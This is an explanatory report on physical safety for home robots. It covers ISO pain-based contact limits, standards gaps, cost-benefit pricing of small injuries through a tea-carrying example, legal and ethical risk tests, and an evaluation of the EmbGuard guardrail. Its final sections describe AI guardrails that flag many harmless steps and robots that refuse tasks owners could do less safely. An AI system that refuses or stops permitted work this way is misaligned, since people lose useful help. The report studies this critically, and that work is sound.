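The limits are meant to keep contact at or below the onset of pain, where pressure starts to hurt slightly. Researchers at the University of Mainz in Germany pressed a small probe slowly against 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body, and ISO based its pressure limits on the results. The force limits for blunt contact have a weaker basis. According to Behrens and colleagues, ISO estimated them from published literature and regards them as preliminary.

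Behrens and colleagues set out to replace them with measurements. They tested 112 people of working age at 28 places on the body, though not every person at every place. To imitate trapping, they pressed a probe into the skin at a millimetre per second until the volunteer pushed a button. To imitate a collision, they swung a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg, a little faster each time, until the volunteer said it hurt. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they wouldn't tense up before a blow. The doctors involved ruled out tests on the neck muscle because important nerves run close to it.

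The table sets the limits that Behrens and colleagues propose for blunt contact beside those in the specification.

| Place | Trapped: ISO | Trapped: measured | Impact: ISO | Impact: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the hand | 140 N | 150 N | 280 N | 250 N |
| Palm | 140 N | 150 N | 280 N | 330 N |
| Breastbone | 140 N | 80 N | 280 N | 110 N |
| Chest muscle (men only) | 140 N | 60 N | 280 N | 110 N |
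| Jaw muscle | 65 N | 40 N | 65 N | 70 N |

The hand limits agree well with the measurements, but the chest limits look much too high. If 110 newtons is the right figure for an impact on the chest, the light arm in the earlier example should approach at 0.37 metres per second instead of 0.93.

Even the measured limits allow some pain. Behrens and colleagues set them at the 75th percentile, the same level as ISO's pressure limits, so three-quarters of people would feel slight pain at that force. According to their fitted curve, about 95% of a group that is 70% male would feel at least slight pain at the current chest limit of 140 newtons, applied to the breastbone. A robot maker that keeps to the limits therefore can't promise customers that contact won't hurt.

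The pressure limits are also in doubt. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz procedure on 11 people with the same shape of probe, and the Mainz thresholds were on average 2.8 times as high as theirs. Eleven people is a small group, but *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports thresholds much closer to the lower figures, from tests on 90 Korean men at 15 places on the body. Until somebody explains the gap, a cautious team would use the lower values for edges and corners.

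### Pain or injury as the line

Pain is easier to study than injury, because an ethics committee will let researchers hurt volunteers slightly but is unlikely to let them bruise hundreds of people. In healthy adults, pain also seems to come before injury. None of the volunteers in the study by Behrens and colleagues had even slight skin damage. Han and colleagues struck 37 men aged 19 to 32 on the upper arm and thigh with a metal cylinder and a blunt metal wedge, raising the speed in steps from 0.8 metres per second until the man felt pain or the speed reached 2 metres per second. They found no bruises and two cases of reddened skin, both on the thigh from the wedge.

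Behrens and colleagues cite early studies in which bruising or swelling began at about three times the force that first caused pain. They know of only one study of the onset of injury that tested several volunteers, and it was a pilot. If the ratio holds, robots could move about three times as fast under a standard that limited force to the onset of bruising or swelling as under one that limited it to the onset of pain, because permitted speed rises in proportion to force. The researchers expect pain limits to make robots slow, so they suggest that future standards might include limits based on the onset of injury.

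A team should not simply triple the limits in the specification, though. On the breastbone, three times the measured pain limit for an impact is 330 newtons, and the specification already permits 280, so its chest limit may leave little margin before a bruise.

Sami Haddadin and colleagues studied injury more directly in their 2012 paper, *On making robots understand safety*, which links a robot's mass, speed and shape to the injury it would cause. According to Han and colleagues, clinicians in this line of research examined pig tissue after collisions, and engineers used the results to control robots. The robot can then have a different speed limit for each surface that might hit someone, with a lower limit for a wedge than for a ball.

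Any limit on how hard a robot may touch a person has to account for shape. Zanella and colleagues point out that the same energy causes sharp pain through a needle and little or none through a foam ball. Injury is a more objective measure than pain, which varies with mood and attention, but most injury data come from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, none of which reliably shows when a living person starts to bruise.

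Pain onset is the better limit for routine contact, such as when a robot brushes past someone in a hallway or hands over a cup. Few people would keep a machine that hurt them slightly several times a day, even if it never left a mark. For rare collisions after a fault, the risk of injury matters more than brief pain, so a team could reasonably accept a higher force once better bruising data exist. Another possible limit is the most pain a person is willing to bear. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) measured both thresholds in 40 healthy men. The higher threshold is a poor fit for homes because children and guests have not agreed to bear pain.

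### Children and frail skin

None of these volunteers was a child, and hardly any were old. The German study accepted people from 16 to 67 and excluded anyone with a health condition that might cause complications. The 2014 edition of ISO's standard for personal care robots left more complete figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women to possible future editions. A team building a family robot therefore has no tested contact limit for a toddler or a frail grandparent.

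Some of the differences between adults and children can still be worked out. An arm at the height of an adult's thigh may be level with a toddler's face. For the Franka arm, the average permitted speed falls from 1.54 metres per second at the thigh to 0.22 at the face, so a home robot that sees a small child should slow to about a seventh of its speed for that reason alone. Children are also lighter, so a small child moves away more easily when a robot bumps them. This lowers the peak force, but the child is also more likely to fall over.

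Old skin can tear when something drags across it, and the pain experiments don't cover this well. For slow pressing, Behrens and colleagues used a probe that measured only the force straight into the skin, so they could not tell whether sideways forces contributed to the pain. A robot helping someone out of a chair could keep well within the limits and still tear the skin on a forearm. Some people also feel less pain than others, for example because diabetes has dulled their sensation. Someone with numb feet may not pull away or complain until the robot has done real damage. Han and colleagues excluded people with diabetes from their 2024 tests.

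Teams often deal with such gaps by adding a safety factor, for example by halving the adult limit. This is a sensible stopgap, but no evidence supports choosing one half.

### The rules for home robots

Home robots have their own standard, ISO 13482. The edition in force, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers mobile servants, machines that assist a person's movements, and machines that carry people. It requires makers to reduce risks to an acceptable level, but ISO warns in the text that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from collisions existed at the time. A maker can therefore follow the standard without having to meet a recognised force limit for a child's hand or an adult's chest.

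Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. In the EU, the General Product Safety Regulation requires consumer products to be safe whether or not a standard covers them. Following a recognised standard is mainly a convenient way for a maker to show that it took care.

The second edition of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is due to replace the 2014 edition, and its final draft was in the approval phase in June 2026. Its scope is wider and includes robots in commercial use as well as personal ones. The version that ISO circulated for comment in August 2024 has separate clauses on collisions, intended physical contact, hot surfaces, fluids and robots that become unstable while carrying a load. It also has annexes linking it to EU machinery law.

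The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes many of the safety standards for household appliances, is drafting another standard, IEC 63682. DIN's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), the German edition of the draft, appeared in June 2026, when the draft was at the stage where national committees vote on it. The draft deals with hazards to "all persons", which is a better starting point for a home than limits based on healthy workers. But it covers only indoor appliances, so robot mowers and sidewalk delivery robots will need other rules.

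These documents are harder to apply to robots that balance actively. An emergency stop that cuts the power halts a wheeled robot but can make a two-legged robot fall over. A fall that lowered NEO's centre of gravity by 70 cm would release about 200 joules, seven times the robot's kinetic energy at walking speed. ISO has a separate project for such machines, ISO 25785-1, but it is aimed at industrial robots.

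The revised ISO 10218 doesn't fill the gap either. Akshay Chalana, a reader commenting on The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), notes that the standard can now apply to a humanoid's arms in a factory, but not to the hazards of its walking or to any household use. The IEEE Humanoid Study Group's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) treats the risks particular to humanoids as a separate subject. Until there is a standard for balancing robots in homes, makers of home humanoids have to decide for themselves what counts as a safe stop.

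Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticizes the ISO 13482 revision in an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Lee argues that safety in a home depends on people as well as the robot, because each changes how the other behaves. For example, somebody who has learned that the robot always stops may start stepping in front of it. Lee says the draft acknowledges such hazards but has no binding criteria or test methods for them and no means of enforcement. Lee also asks whose way of walking and whose idea of acceptable risk the standard treats as normal, given that older people have no systematic place in the groups that write it.

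The 2024 draft partly supports this. It does cover autonomous decisions, in a clause with a subsection on verifying and validating them. But its example of a test for braking distance is in an informative annex, which nobody has to follow. The complaint about enforcement is weaker, because ISO leaves enforcement of all its standards to regulators and courts. Lee's strongest point is about older people. The experiments used to set the contact limits left most of them out, and a committee without older members is less likely to notice.

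### Harms that contact limits miss

Contact limits apply when a robot, or something it is holding, presses against a person. Many of the injuries a home robot could cause happen in other ways.

A robot can brush an elbow with 20 newtons of force, far below every limit in the specification, and still tip a mug of hot tea into someone's lap. A robot that carries hot drinks therefore also needs limits on tilt and braking.

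**Dropped objects.** A half-kilogram mug that slips from a gripper one metre above the floor lands at 4.4 metres per second. If it hits the hand of a child playing there, the formula gives a force of about 860 newtons, three times the limit for a brief impact. This is a rough figure because the formula is unreliable for hands and the limit is for adults. Even so, the mug would hit harder than an arm slowed to protect hands, and a team that slows the arm but ignores the grip has not addressed that force.

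**Trips.** A person can trip over a robot vacuum parked in a dark corridor, even though it meets every speed limit and applies no force to anyone before the fall. Zanella and colleagues raise a similar case, asking how a robot could stay safe when a person runs into it while it is standing still. In a home, the robot can at least park out of the way and keep a light on.

**Long contact.** The limits cover collisions and trapping, and Zanella and colleagues note that standards have paid little attention to prolonged contact. A robot that steadies someone on the stairs or helps them out of bed may hold on for minutes, and it can strain a joint without ever applying a painful amount of force.

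**Doors.** A door multiplies the robot's force near the hinge. Suppose a robot closes a door by pushing at the handle, 80 cm from the hinge, with a gentle 20 newtons. A finger in the gap 2 cm from the hinge gets forty times that force, or 800 newtons, when the limit for a trapped hand is 140 newtons. The robot's sensors register only the 20 newtons at the handle. To stay within the limit, the robot would have to push with no more than 3.5 newtons, which may not move the door. Covering the hinge gap, or checking it before pushing, protects the finger better than any force limit on the arm.

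## Weighing a small injury against a useful task

A robot that stays within every contact limit may still have to decide whether to carry hot tea past somebody's elbow. To decide, it must compare the value of the trip with the harm it might do. Economists usually make such comparisons in money, because they need a common unit for a saved minute, a bruise and a burn.

Let B be the value of the task to the person who asked for it, H the cost of an injury, and p the probability of that injury that the robot adds by doing the task. The decision rule has three parts:

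- Do the task if B is greater than pH.
- Take a precaution costing c if it lowers pH by more than c.
- Ask somebody, or decline, if that works out better than every way of going ahead.

If the task could cause several injuries, pH is the sum of each injury's probability times its severity. Declining counts as zero because it leaves everyone as they would have been without a robot. Asking has a downside because it interrupts people.

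If the robot doesn't bring the tea, the person will usually carry it, and people spill tea too. So p is the robot's chance of scalding someone minus the person's own chance. For an owner whose hands shake, p may well be negative, which means it is safer for the robot to carry the mug. If the owner would have gone without tea, p is just the robot's chance of scalding someone. An assessor who counts the robot's spills but not the owner's will push the design towards too much caution, and a maker who compares the robot with an unusually clumsy owner will push it towards too little.

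### What a small injury costs

Governments put prices on injuries to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. American agencies often start from the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, puts it at $14.2 million. This figure values small reductions in risk, not any particular person's life. Roughly, 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, or $14.2 million together to prevent one death.

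FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026), from the US agency that regulates trucks and buses, values injuries as fractions of that sum. The fraction is 0.003 for grade 1, the lowest on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, 0.047 for grade 2 and 0.105 for grade 3. A grade 1 injury therefore costs $42,600, not counting medical bills and lost work.

0.3% of a life is far too much for a bruise. For someone with 40 years left to live, it equals 44 days, and nobody would give up that much time to avoid a bruised shin. The fraction is an average for grade 1, which also includes injuries that need a doctor.

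The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has a more detailed tool, which prices injuries by type and where the person was treated. *The Consumer Product Safety Commission's Revised Injury Cost Model* (Lawrence, Miller and colleagues, 2018) adds up the costs of medical care, lost work, and pain and suffering. For a scald treated in an emergency room, these are $1,896, $1,745 and $36,901 respectively, in 2010 dollars. The table converts the model's totals very roughly to today's prices and shows how much added risk a trip worth one dollar could justify.

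| Injury | Cost in the model | Rough cost today | Break-even chance for a $1 trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruise, with no treatment or lost work | $100 (1995 dollars) | $200 | 1 in 200 |
| Bruise seen by a doctor | $5,048 (2010 dollars) | $7,500 | 1 in 7,500 |
| Scald treated in an emergency room | $40,542 (2010 dollars) | $60,000 | 1 in 60,000 |
| Scald needing a hospital stay | $195,934 (2010 dollars) | $300,000 | 1 in 300,000 |

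The break-even chance is 300 times lower for a scald that needs emergency treatment than for an untreated bruise, and 1,500 times lower for a scald that needs a hospital stay. A robot therefore can't use a single acceptable probability for all "minor harm", especially when the same splash of tea could cause either scald, depending on whom it hits.

The $100 price for a bruise is the least reliable number in the table. Lawrence and colleagues estimate pain and suffering from what American juries awarded to injured people, and only about six of the 648 verdicts they analyzed involved nothing worse than minor bruises and grazes. The smallest award for pain and suffering in their data was $224, so the $100 figure is an extrapolation. They also point out that the model doesn't cover injuries for which nobody sought treatment, and most injuries caused by a cautious home robot would be of this kind.

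The same researchers offer a second method, based on lost years of healthy life. It values the pain of a bruise seen by a doctor at about $1,400 instead of $3,600, and that of a scald needing a hospital stay at about $490,000 instead of $141,000. They consider its estimate for bruises too low, because the method counts only effects on the ability to work. For serious scalds, though, a team should at least check whether its decision would stay the same at a price three times as high.

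British figures suggest a similar range for small injuries. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), currently lists costs of £1,300 for a workplace injury with up to six days' absence and £45,600 for one with a longer absence in its *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* valued minor cuts and bruises with a quick and complete recovery at £300 in 2003, which would be around £550 today. Several hundred dollars is therefore a reasonable price for an injury that heals with first aid.

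### Carrying the tea

Suppose the robot saves its owner three minutes by fetching the tea. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists a federal value of $21.80 an hour for time spent on local personal travel. At that rate, three minutes are worth $1.09.

A robot should not treat the break-even chance of injury as a target. At one bruise in 200 trips, a robot that makes ten trips a day would bruise somebody every 20 days. Each trip might still be worth the risk by that calculation, but the second part of the rule also applies. If the robot could prevent most of those bruises by taking a second longer, the delay would cost less than one cent and save most of a dollar.

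For the tea, the robot has to pass someone sitting on the sofa. It can go as it is, fit a lid first, or stop and ask the seated person to make room. Nobody has measured how often robots scald people, so the probabilities here are invented:

- The owner carrying an open mug would scald the seated person on 10 trips in 100,000, and the robot on 30. A lid cuts the robot's chance to a tenth, and asking cuts it to a fifth.
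- The lid takes 20 seconds, which costs 12 cents. Asking takes 30 seconds from two people, which costs 36 cents.
- If an adult is on the sofa, 95% of scalds heal with first aid, at $500 each, and 5% need emergency treatment. The average scald costs $3,475.
- If the adult has a toddler on their lap, 60% heal with first aid, 35% need emergency treatment and 5% a hospital stay. The average is $36,300.

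If the robot uses the lid and only an adult is on the sofa, the trip is worth $1.00 − $0.12 + (10 − 3)/100,000 × $3,475 = $1.12. The harm term is positive because the robot with a lid is safer than the owner without one.

| Option | Scalds per 100,000 trips | Net value, adult | Net value, toddler on lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline, so the owner carries it | 10 | $0 | $0 |
| Go | 30 | $0.31 | −$6.26 |
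| Ask | 6 | $0.78 | $2.09 |
| Fit a lid | 3 | $1.12 | $3.42 |
| Fit a lid and ask | 0.6 | $0.85 | $3.93 |

With an adult, the robot should fit the lid and say nothing, because asking as well would cost 36 cents and prevent only 8 cents of expected harm. With a toddler, asking would prevent 87 cents of expected harm, so the robot should ask. If the house has no lid, it should ask in both cases.

Refusing to carry the tea near a toddler is worse than three of the alternatives, because the owner then carries an open mug past the child. This ranking depends on the owner's habits. If the owner would scald the child on only one trip in 100,000, the lid alone is worth 15 cents and the lid with a question is worth 67 cents.

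Some conclusions don't need precise probabilities. For example, with an adult on the sofa, the lid pays for itself as long as an open mug would scald someone more than once in about 26,000 trips. The dollar value assigned to a small injury matters more. A team that used the transport figure of $42,600 for every first-aid scald would find that carrying an open mug past an adult loses $7.69 a trip instead of gaining 31 cents.

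A robot doesn't have to do these sums in the kitchen, because its designers can use them beforehand to choose the danger score at which it adds a precaution. Suppose the scores follow the same bell curves as in the earlier threshold example, with hazardous situations averaging d. If a share q of situations is hazardous, and a precaution costing c prevents expected harm r in each of those, the best threshold is:

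t = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[c(1 − q) / ((r − c)q)]

Suppose d = 2, one situation in 20 is hazardous, and a precaution costs 12 cents. If the precaution prevents $1.20 of harm in a hazardous situation, the best threshold is 1.37, and the robot misses 26% of hazards and takes a needless precaution in 9% of safe situations. If the precaution prevents $12 of harm, as it might with a toddler nearby, the best threshold is 0.17, and the robot misses 3% of hazards and takes a needless precaution in 43% of safe situations. Frequent needless precautions can therefore be justified when each one is cheap and the possible injury is bad.

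### Legal tests of acceptable risk

The best-known legal version of the rule comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 American appeals court decision. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's liability depends on whether B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution (c in the rule above), P is the probability of the accident and L is the injury. Sending a robot with an open mug past an adult would fail this test, because a lid costs 12 cents and prevents 94 cents of expected harm.

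Hand also saw that a precaution can be too burdensome. He wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", and that even someone who lives aboard has to go ashore at times. Courts, however, mostly hear about too little caution, because a scalded guest may sue but hardly anyone sues over a robot's refusal to bring tea. A maker who thinks only about lawsuits therefore has a reason to make the robot over-cautious. Product liability law strengthens that reason, since a maker in the US or the EU can have to pay for a defective product even if it wasn't negligent.

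British workplace law is deliberately weighted towards safety. Employers must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a duty that would cover a restaurant's serving robot but not one in a private kitchen. They have to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, so a precaution can be compulsory even if it costs more than it saves. The Health and Safety Executive's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces this test to a 1949 case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, and gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees is obviously too much, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously justified.

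Gross disproportion has no fixed formula, but HSE mentions rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors have used, under which costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. Asking an adult to make room when the mug already has a lid costs about 4.3 times what it saves. A restaurant could therefore skip the request if it applied a factor of 2 or 3, but not if it applied a factor of 10.

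HSE expects employers to follow established good practice first and to use cost-benefit analysis mainly where none exists, as with much new technology. Employers may not use the analysis to undermine existing good practice. If lids on hot drinks become standard for serving robots, a restaurant won't be able to use a cost-benefit analysis to justify leaving them off. But HSE also warns its staff that ALARP doesn't mean zero risk, and that a few firms adopting a stricter standard doesn't make it compulsory for the rest.

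The EU's method for grading the risk of consumer products leaves out cost. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) sets out the method for national authorities. They describe in up to five steps how the harm could happen, multiply the probabilities of the steps, and look up the result in a grid.

| Chance of the harm over the product's life | Heals after first aid | May need a hospital visit | Normally needs a hospital stay, with lasting effects | Life-threatening or severely disabling |
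|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 in 2 | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 2 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Under 1 in a million | Low | Low | Low | Low |

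The lowest level of severity is almost the same as a minor injury and never counts as a serious risk, however likely. But the probabilities cover the product's whole life, which makes the grid much stricter than it looks. A robot that carries two mugs a day past an adult for five years makes 3,650 trips. With an open mug, the chance of at least one scald that needs emergency treatment is about 5%, which is a serious risk. With a lid, it is about 0.5%, which is still a high risk. For the risk to be low, the robot could cause such a scald only once in about 36 million trips, while a dollar's worth of convenience per trip would justify one in 60,000.

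The gap arises because the grid leaves out the benefit of the tea and doesn't subtract the owner's own spills. On the same invented figures, an owner carrying an open mug twice a day would also rate as a serious risk. A team can use the grid to identify which injuries might lead to a recall, but it would be a poor guide to how fast a robot should walk. It also isn't meant as a design target. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2018), which contains an earlier version of the method, says manufacturers should not use it "just to avoid serious risks".

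When a robot works near small children, the authorities may not need the grid. They can presume a serious risk if a product is likely to cause one of the two worst levels of harm and people can't reasonably be expected to protect themselves. A robot that could badly scald a toddler seems to meet both conditions.

### People who never agreed to the risk

The decision rule adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. When a robot brings its owner tea, a guest on the sofa risks being scalded without benefiting from the task, and may not have known there was a robot in the house. A toddler can't consent to that risk. Pedestrians never agreed to share the sidewalk with delivery robots, and many will never order from one.

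In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a presumption that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. If nothing could override that right, nobody could drive a car or light a stove. So Hansson allows people to impose a risk on someone if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but each also gains from being able to drive.

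Hansson's test can give a different answer from the sum. Having the robot carry an open mug past an adult guest has a net value of 31 cents, but the owner gains a dollar while the guest loses 70 cents through a threefold risk of being scalded. The test rules out the trip unless the guest gets something in return, such as tea brought by the same robot. If the mug has a lid, the guest is safer than if the owner had carried the mug, and has little reason to object. The same is true of the toddler.

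Hansson's test is weak because "system" is vague. If it includes everything that robots do for society, almost everyone gains something and almost any risk passes. A team can guard against this by working out the balance of benefit and risk separately for owners, guests, children and passers-by. A wheelchair user who never orders deliveries but keeps finding robots on the curb ramp is worse off in any honest version of that calculation. An owner who lives alone may reasonably choose a faster and rougher setting, as long as the robot stops using it when somebody else comes in.

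Some people would also give more weight to harm to children. In 2024 the CPSC adopted guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's, but it went back to a single value in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the commission cited the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had written that there was "no sound rationale" for the approach. In the tea example, noticing a child on the sofa would matter more than doubling the value placed on the child's injury.

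### Many bruises and one bad burn

At the prices above, 300 bruises are as bad as one scald that needs emergency treatment, and 1,500 are as bad as one that puts somebody in hospital. Many people would reject that and choose 1,500 bruised shins in 1,500 homes over one child in a burns unit. They would probably choose 15,000 bruises too.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues against adding up many people's minor complaints to outweigh one person's serious complaint. In his example, a technician is trapped in a television transmitter and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuers could stop the shocks by interrupting a football match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks they should do so at once, however many viewers there are, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as the technician's.

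Alastair Norcross argues in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that we accept some risk of serious harm for the sake of convenience all the time. A lower speed limit would save lives and take only a little time from each driver, yet most people don't think we have to impose one. The argument is hard to reject for robots. If no amount of convenience could justify any chance of a bad burn, it would be wrong for a robot or a human waiter ever to carry hot tea.

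Scanlon's technician is already suffering, though, while a design team deals with small chances of injury spread over many people. Most of us accept a small chance of a bad injury for convenience. That makes adding up harms easier to defend, but it doesn't make the weight given to each injury right. A team that finds 300 bruises clearly better than one burn should give the burn more weight. It could also set a firm limit on the chance of serious injury first, and compare weighted totals only for designs that stay below it. Earlier EU guidelines, reproduced in the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *EU Injury Severity Rating Table*, similarly say that authorities can justifiably put more effort into preventing irreversible harm than temporary discomfort, and that consumers find it hard to accept any injury that someone could easily have avoided.

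It also matters whether the bruises fall on the same person. One person with 300 bruises has a much stronger complaint than any of 300 people with one bruise each. The EU grid does not account for this because it uses the chance that the harm happens at all. A robot that bruises somebody every week therefore gets the same grade as one that will probably bruise somebody once in its lifetime of use.

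### Harm a robot does and harm it fails to prevent

The rule treats a scald caused by the robot as no worse than one caused by the owner. Many people think that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, which would give the robot a reason to decline the task even when it could carry the hot liquid more safely than the owner.

In *The Paralysis Argument* (2021), William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen show that giving more weight to harms we cause than to harms we prevent can imply that we should do as little as possible. Even driving to the shops slightly changes when other people arrive places, whom they meet and when they have children. Over the following decades, those changes will lead to some deaths and prevent others, probably in similar numbers. If the deaths we cause count for more, the balance is negative for almost anything we do. MacAskill and Mogensen don't recommend doing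 as little as possible. They think the best way to avoid this conclusion is to accept a very demanding duty to benefit people in the long run.

One reply is that the drive to the shops wrongs nobody, because nobody could have foreseen whom it would harm and each person was as likely to gain as to lose. This doesn't justify having a robot carry tea in an open mug, since its designers can foresee exactly who might get scalded, but it does if the mug has a lid, because the person on the sofa is then better off than if the owner had carried the tea.

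Another solution is to give harm done by the robot a greater but finite weight. Suppose each scald it causes counts k times as much as one caused by the owner. Carrying the tea with a lid past an adult is still better than declining if k is below about 12. With a toddler on the sofa, the limit is about 4, or 19 if the robot also asks.

Customers may apply such a weight even if philosophers reject it, but the evidence on how people judge machines is mixed. Bertram Malle and colleagues found in 2015 that people blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several, so people sometimes blame a machine for inaction. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when a driver and an automated car both made mistakes, people blamed the driver more. Both studies used stories about deaths, and people may feel differently about a robot that bruises their shin.

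An owner who is angry at a robot and no longer trusts it may stop using it or return it, so a maker can reasonably include that anger in H. But a maker that sets k very high to avoid complaints may cause more injuries by leaving risky jobs to people who do them worse. A weight of 2 or 3, similar to the lower factors that HSE mentions, would still let the robot carry tea with a lid past an adult or a toddler. With a weight of 10, it would also have to ask before passing the toddler.

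## Recognising a hazard and choosing a response

The tea trip calculation assumed that the robot had already detected that the tea was hot and that a toddler was on the sofa. In practice, its planner or guardrail has to infer both from camera images before it can choose whether to carry the mug, fit a lid or ask. Mistakes at this stage make robots either too cautious or not cautious enough, and the systems tested so far make many of them.

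### A hazard needs an action

Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue in *EMBGUARD* that a robot should judge an action together with the scene. In their example, a power strip lies on the floor below a potted plant. The strip is a hazard, but it does no harm just by being there. Watering the plant is risky because water could run onto the strip, whereas moving the strip is safe and makes it safe to water the plant afterwards. A robot that judges only the scene may refuse even to move the strip, while one that judges only the instruction will water the plant with the strip still there.

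The order and timing of actions also matter. *SAFEMIND* (2025), a collection of test cases for robot planners, divides safety constraints into factual, causal and temporal ones. A factual constraint forbids a state at all times, such as a blade spinning while a hand is inside the machine. A causal constraint fixes an order, such as releasing the pressure before opening a pressure cooker. A temporal constraint sets a time window, such as turning off the stove within two steps. For the tea, a robot might have to keep the mug away from a child's head at all times, fit the lid before lifting the mug, and put it down within a few seconds if a child runs up. A checker given one photo and one action can apply the factual constraint, but it may not have enough information to determine what the robot did earlier or still has to do.

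### Six possible responses

Once the robot has recognised a risk, it has more choices than going ahead or refusing.

| Response | With the tea | When it fits | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Carry the mug as it is | The action doesn't trigger any hazard | The robot has missed a hazard |
| Proceed with precautions | Fit a lid | A cheap change removes most of the risk | The precaution deals with the wrong hazard |
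| Ask | "Which of these mugs is yours?" | A person has information the robot lacks | Too many questions, or careless answers |
| Refuse | Leave the mug on the counter and explain why | Every way of doing the task is worse than not doing it | The owner does it less safely |
| Recover | Lower the mug onto the nearest table | Something changes during the task | A sudden stop spills the tea |
| Hand over | Let a person take the mug or steer the arm | The robot lacks the skill | Nobody is available, or the person is clumsier |

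Asking a person helps when the robot lacks information, but if it lacks skill, it needs to hand the task over. A robot that can't grip a wet mug firmly gains nothing from asking which mug to bring. Once the robot is holding the mug, refusing no longer helps, so it also needs a way to recover. Few published systems offer all six responses. Many guardrails only label an action as safe or unsafe and leave the planner to work out what to do next.

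### EmbGuard

EmbGuard is a guardrail that checks each step of a plan before the robot carries it out. It takes an image of the scene and a short description of the next action, such as "water the plant". It outputs whether the action is risky, the kind of risk, and a description of the hazard. The seven kinds of risk are fire, electricity, slips and falls, cuts, crushing and pinching, contamination, and chemical exposure.

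Choi and colleagues built the training data from 2,400 risky scenarios. They wrote each hazard as a set of relations between objects, such as "power strip beneath plant pot", then varied the objects or the action to produce four kinds of scene.

| Kind of scene | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal risky | The robot waters a plant above a power strip | Risky |
| Selective risky | There is also an unstable table, and the robot puts the plant on it | Risky, because of the table |
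| Decoupled benign | The strip is there, but the robot moves it | Safe |
| Absent benign | The robot waters the plant, and there is no strip | Safe |

The two harmless kinds of scene are meant to prevent over-caution. A model that raises an alarm whenever it sees a power strip fails on the decoupled scenes, and one that raises an alarm at every mention of watering fails on the absent ones. An image generator drew the scenes, and the resulting dataset has 15,100 pairs of image and action, almost half of them harmless. The researchers trained two small vision-language models on these pairs, with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters. The larger one takes about 0.7 seconds per check on a single workstation graphics card.

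They then tested the models on 329 cases photographed in real homes and laboratories. The larger EmbGuard judged 54.3% correctly, compared with 55.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 58.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper rightly calls this competitive, but all three scores are poor. A program that always answered "risky" would score 54.4%, because 179 of the 329 cases are risky. On a balanced sample of 40 photos, people scored 85.6% and both versions of EmbGuard scored 50.5%, which is about chance. EmbGuard scored 71.2% on generated images like those it was trained on, where always answering "risky" would score 63.8%.

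False alarms explain much of the general models' poor performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 83.3% of harmless scenes as risky. A separate test ran the guardrails on every step of 59 simulated household tasks from IS-Bench, which allows both false alarms and missed risks to be compared. The missed-risk figures for EmbGuard are calculated from the paper's other results.

| Guardrail | Risky steps missed | Safe steps flagged |
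|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 57% |
| EmbGuard, 2 billion parameters | about 23% | 60% |
| EmbGuard, 4 billion parameters | about 28% | 39% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | 29% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1 | 36% | 29% |

Choi and colleagues say that EmbGuard significantly reduces false alarms. The larger version raised significantly fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but more than GPT-5.1. In the earlier bell-curve example, hazardous situations scored 2 standard deviations higher than safe ones on average. The error rates of the three general models and the larger EmbGuard all correspond to a gap of roughly 1 standard deviation, so these four differ mainly in their threshold for flagging a hazard. EmbGuard's main achievement is coming close to much larger models at a size that could run on a robot. The general models date from 2025, and newer ones may well be better at telling risky steps from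 safe ones.

All of these false-alarm rates would be too high for a home if every alarm stopped the robot. If errors were independent, GPT-5.1 would raise at least one false alarm in 97% of harmless ten-step chores. A guardrail this inaccurate should therefore trigger easy precautions, such as slowing down or fitting a lid, rather than refusals.

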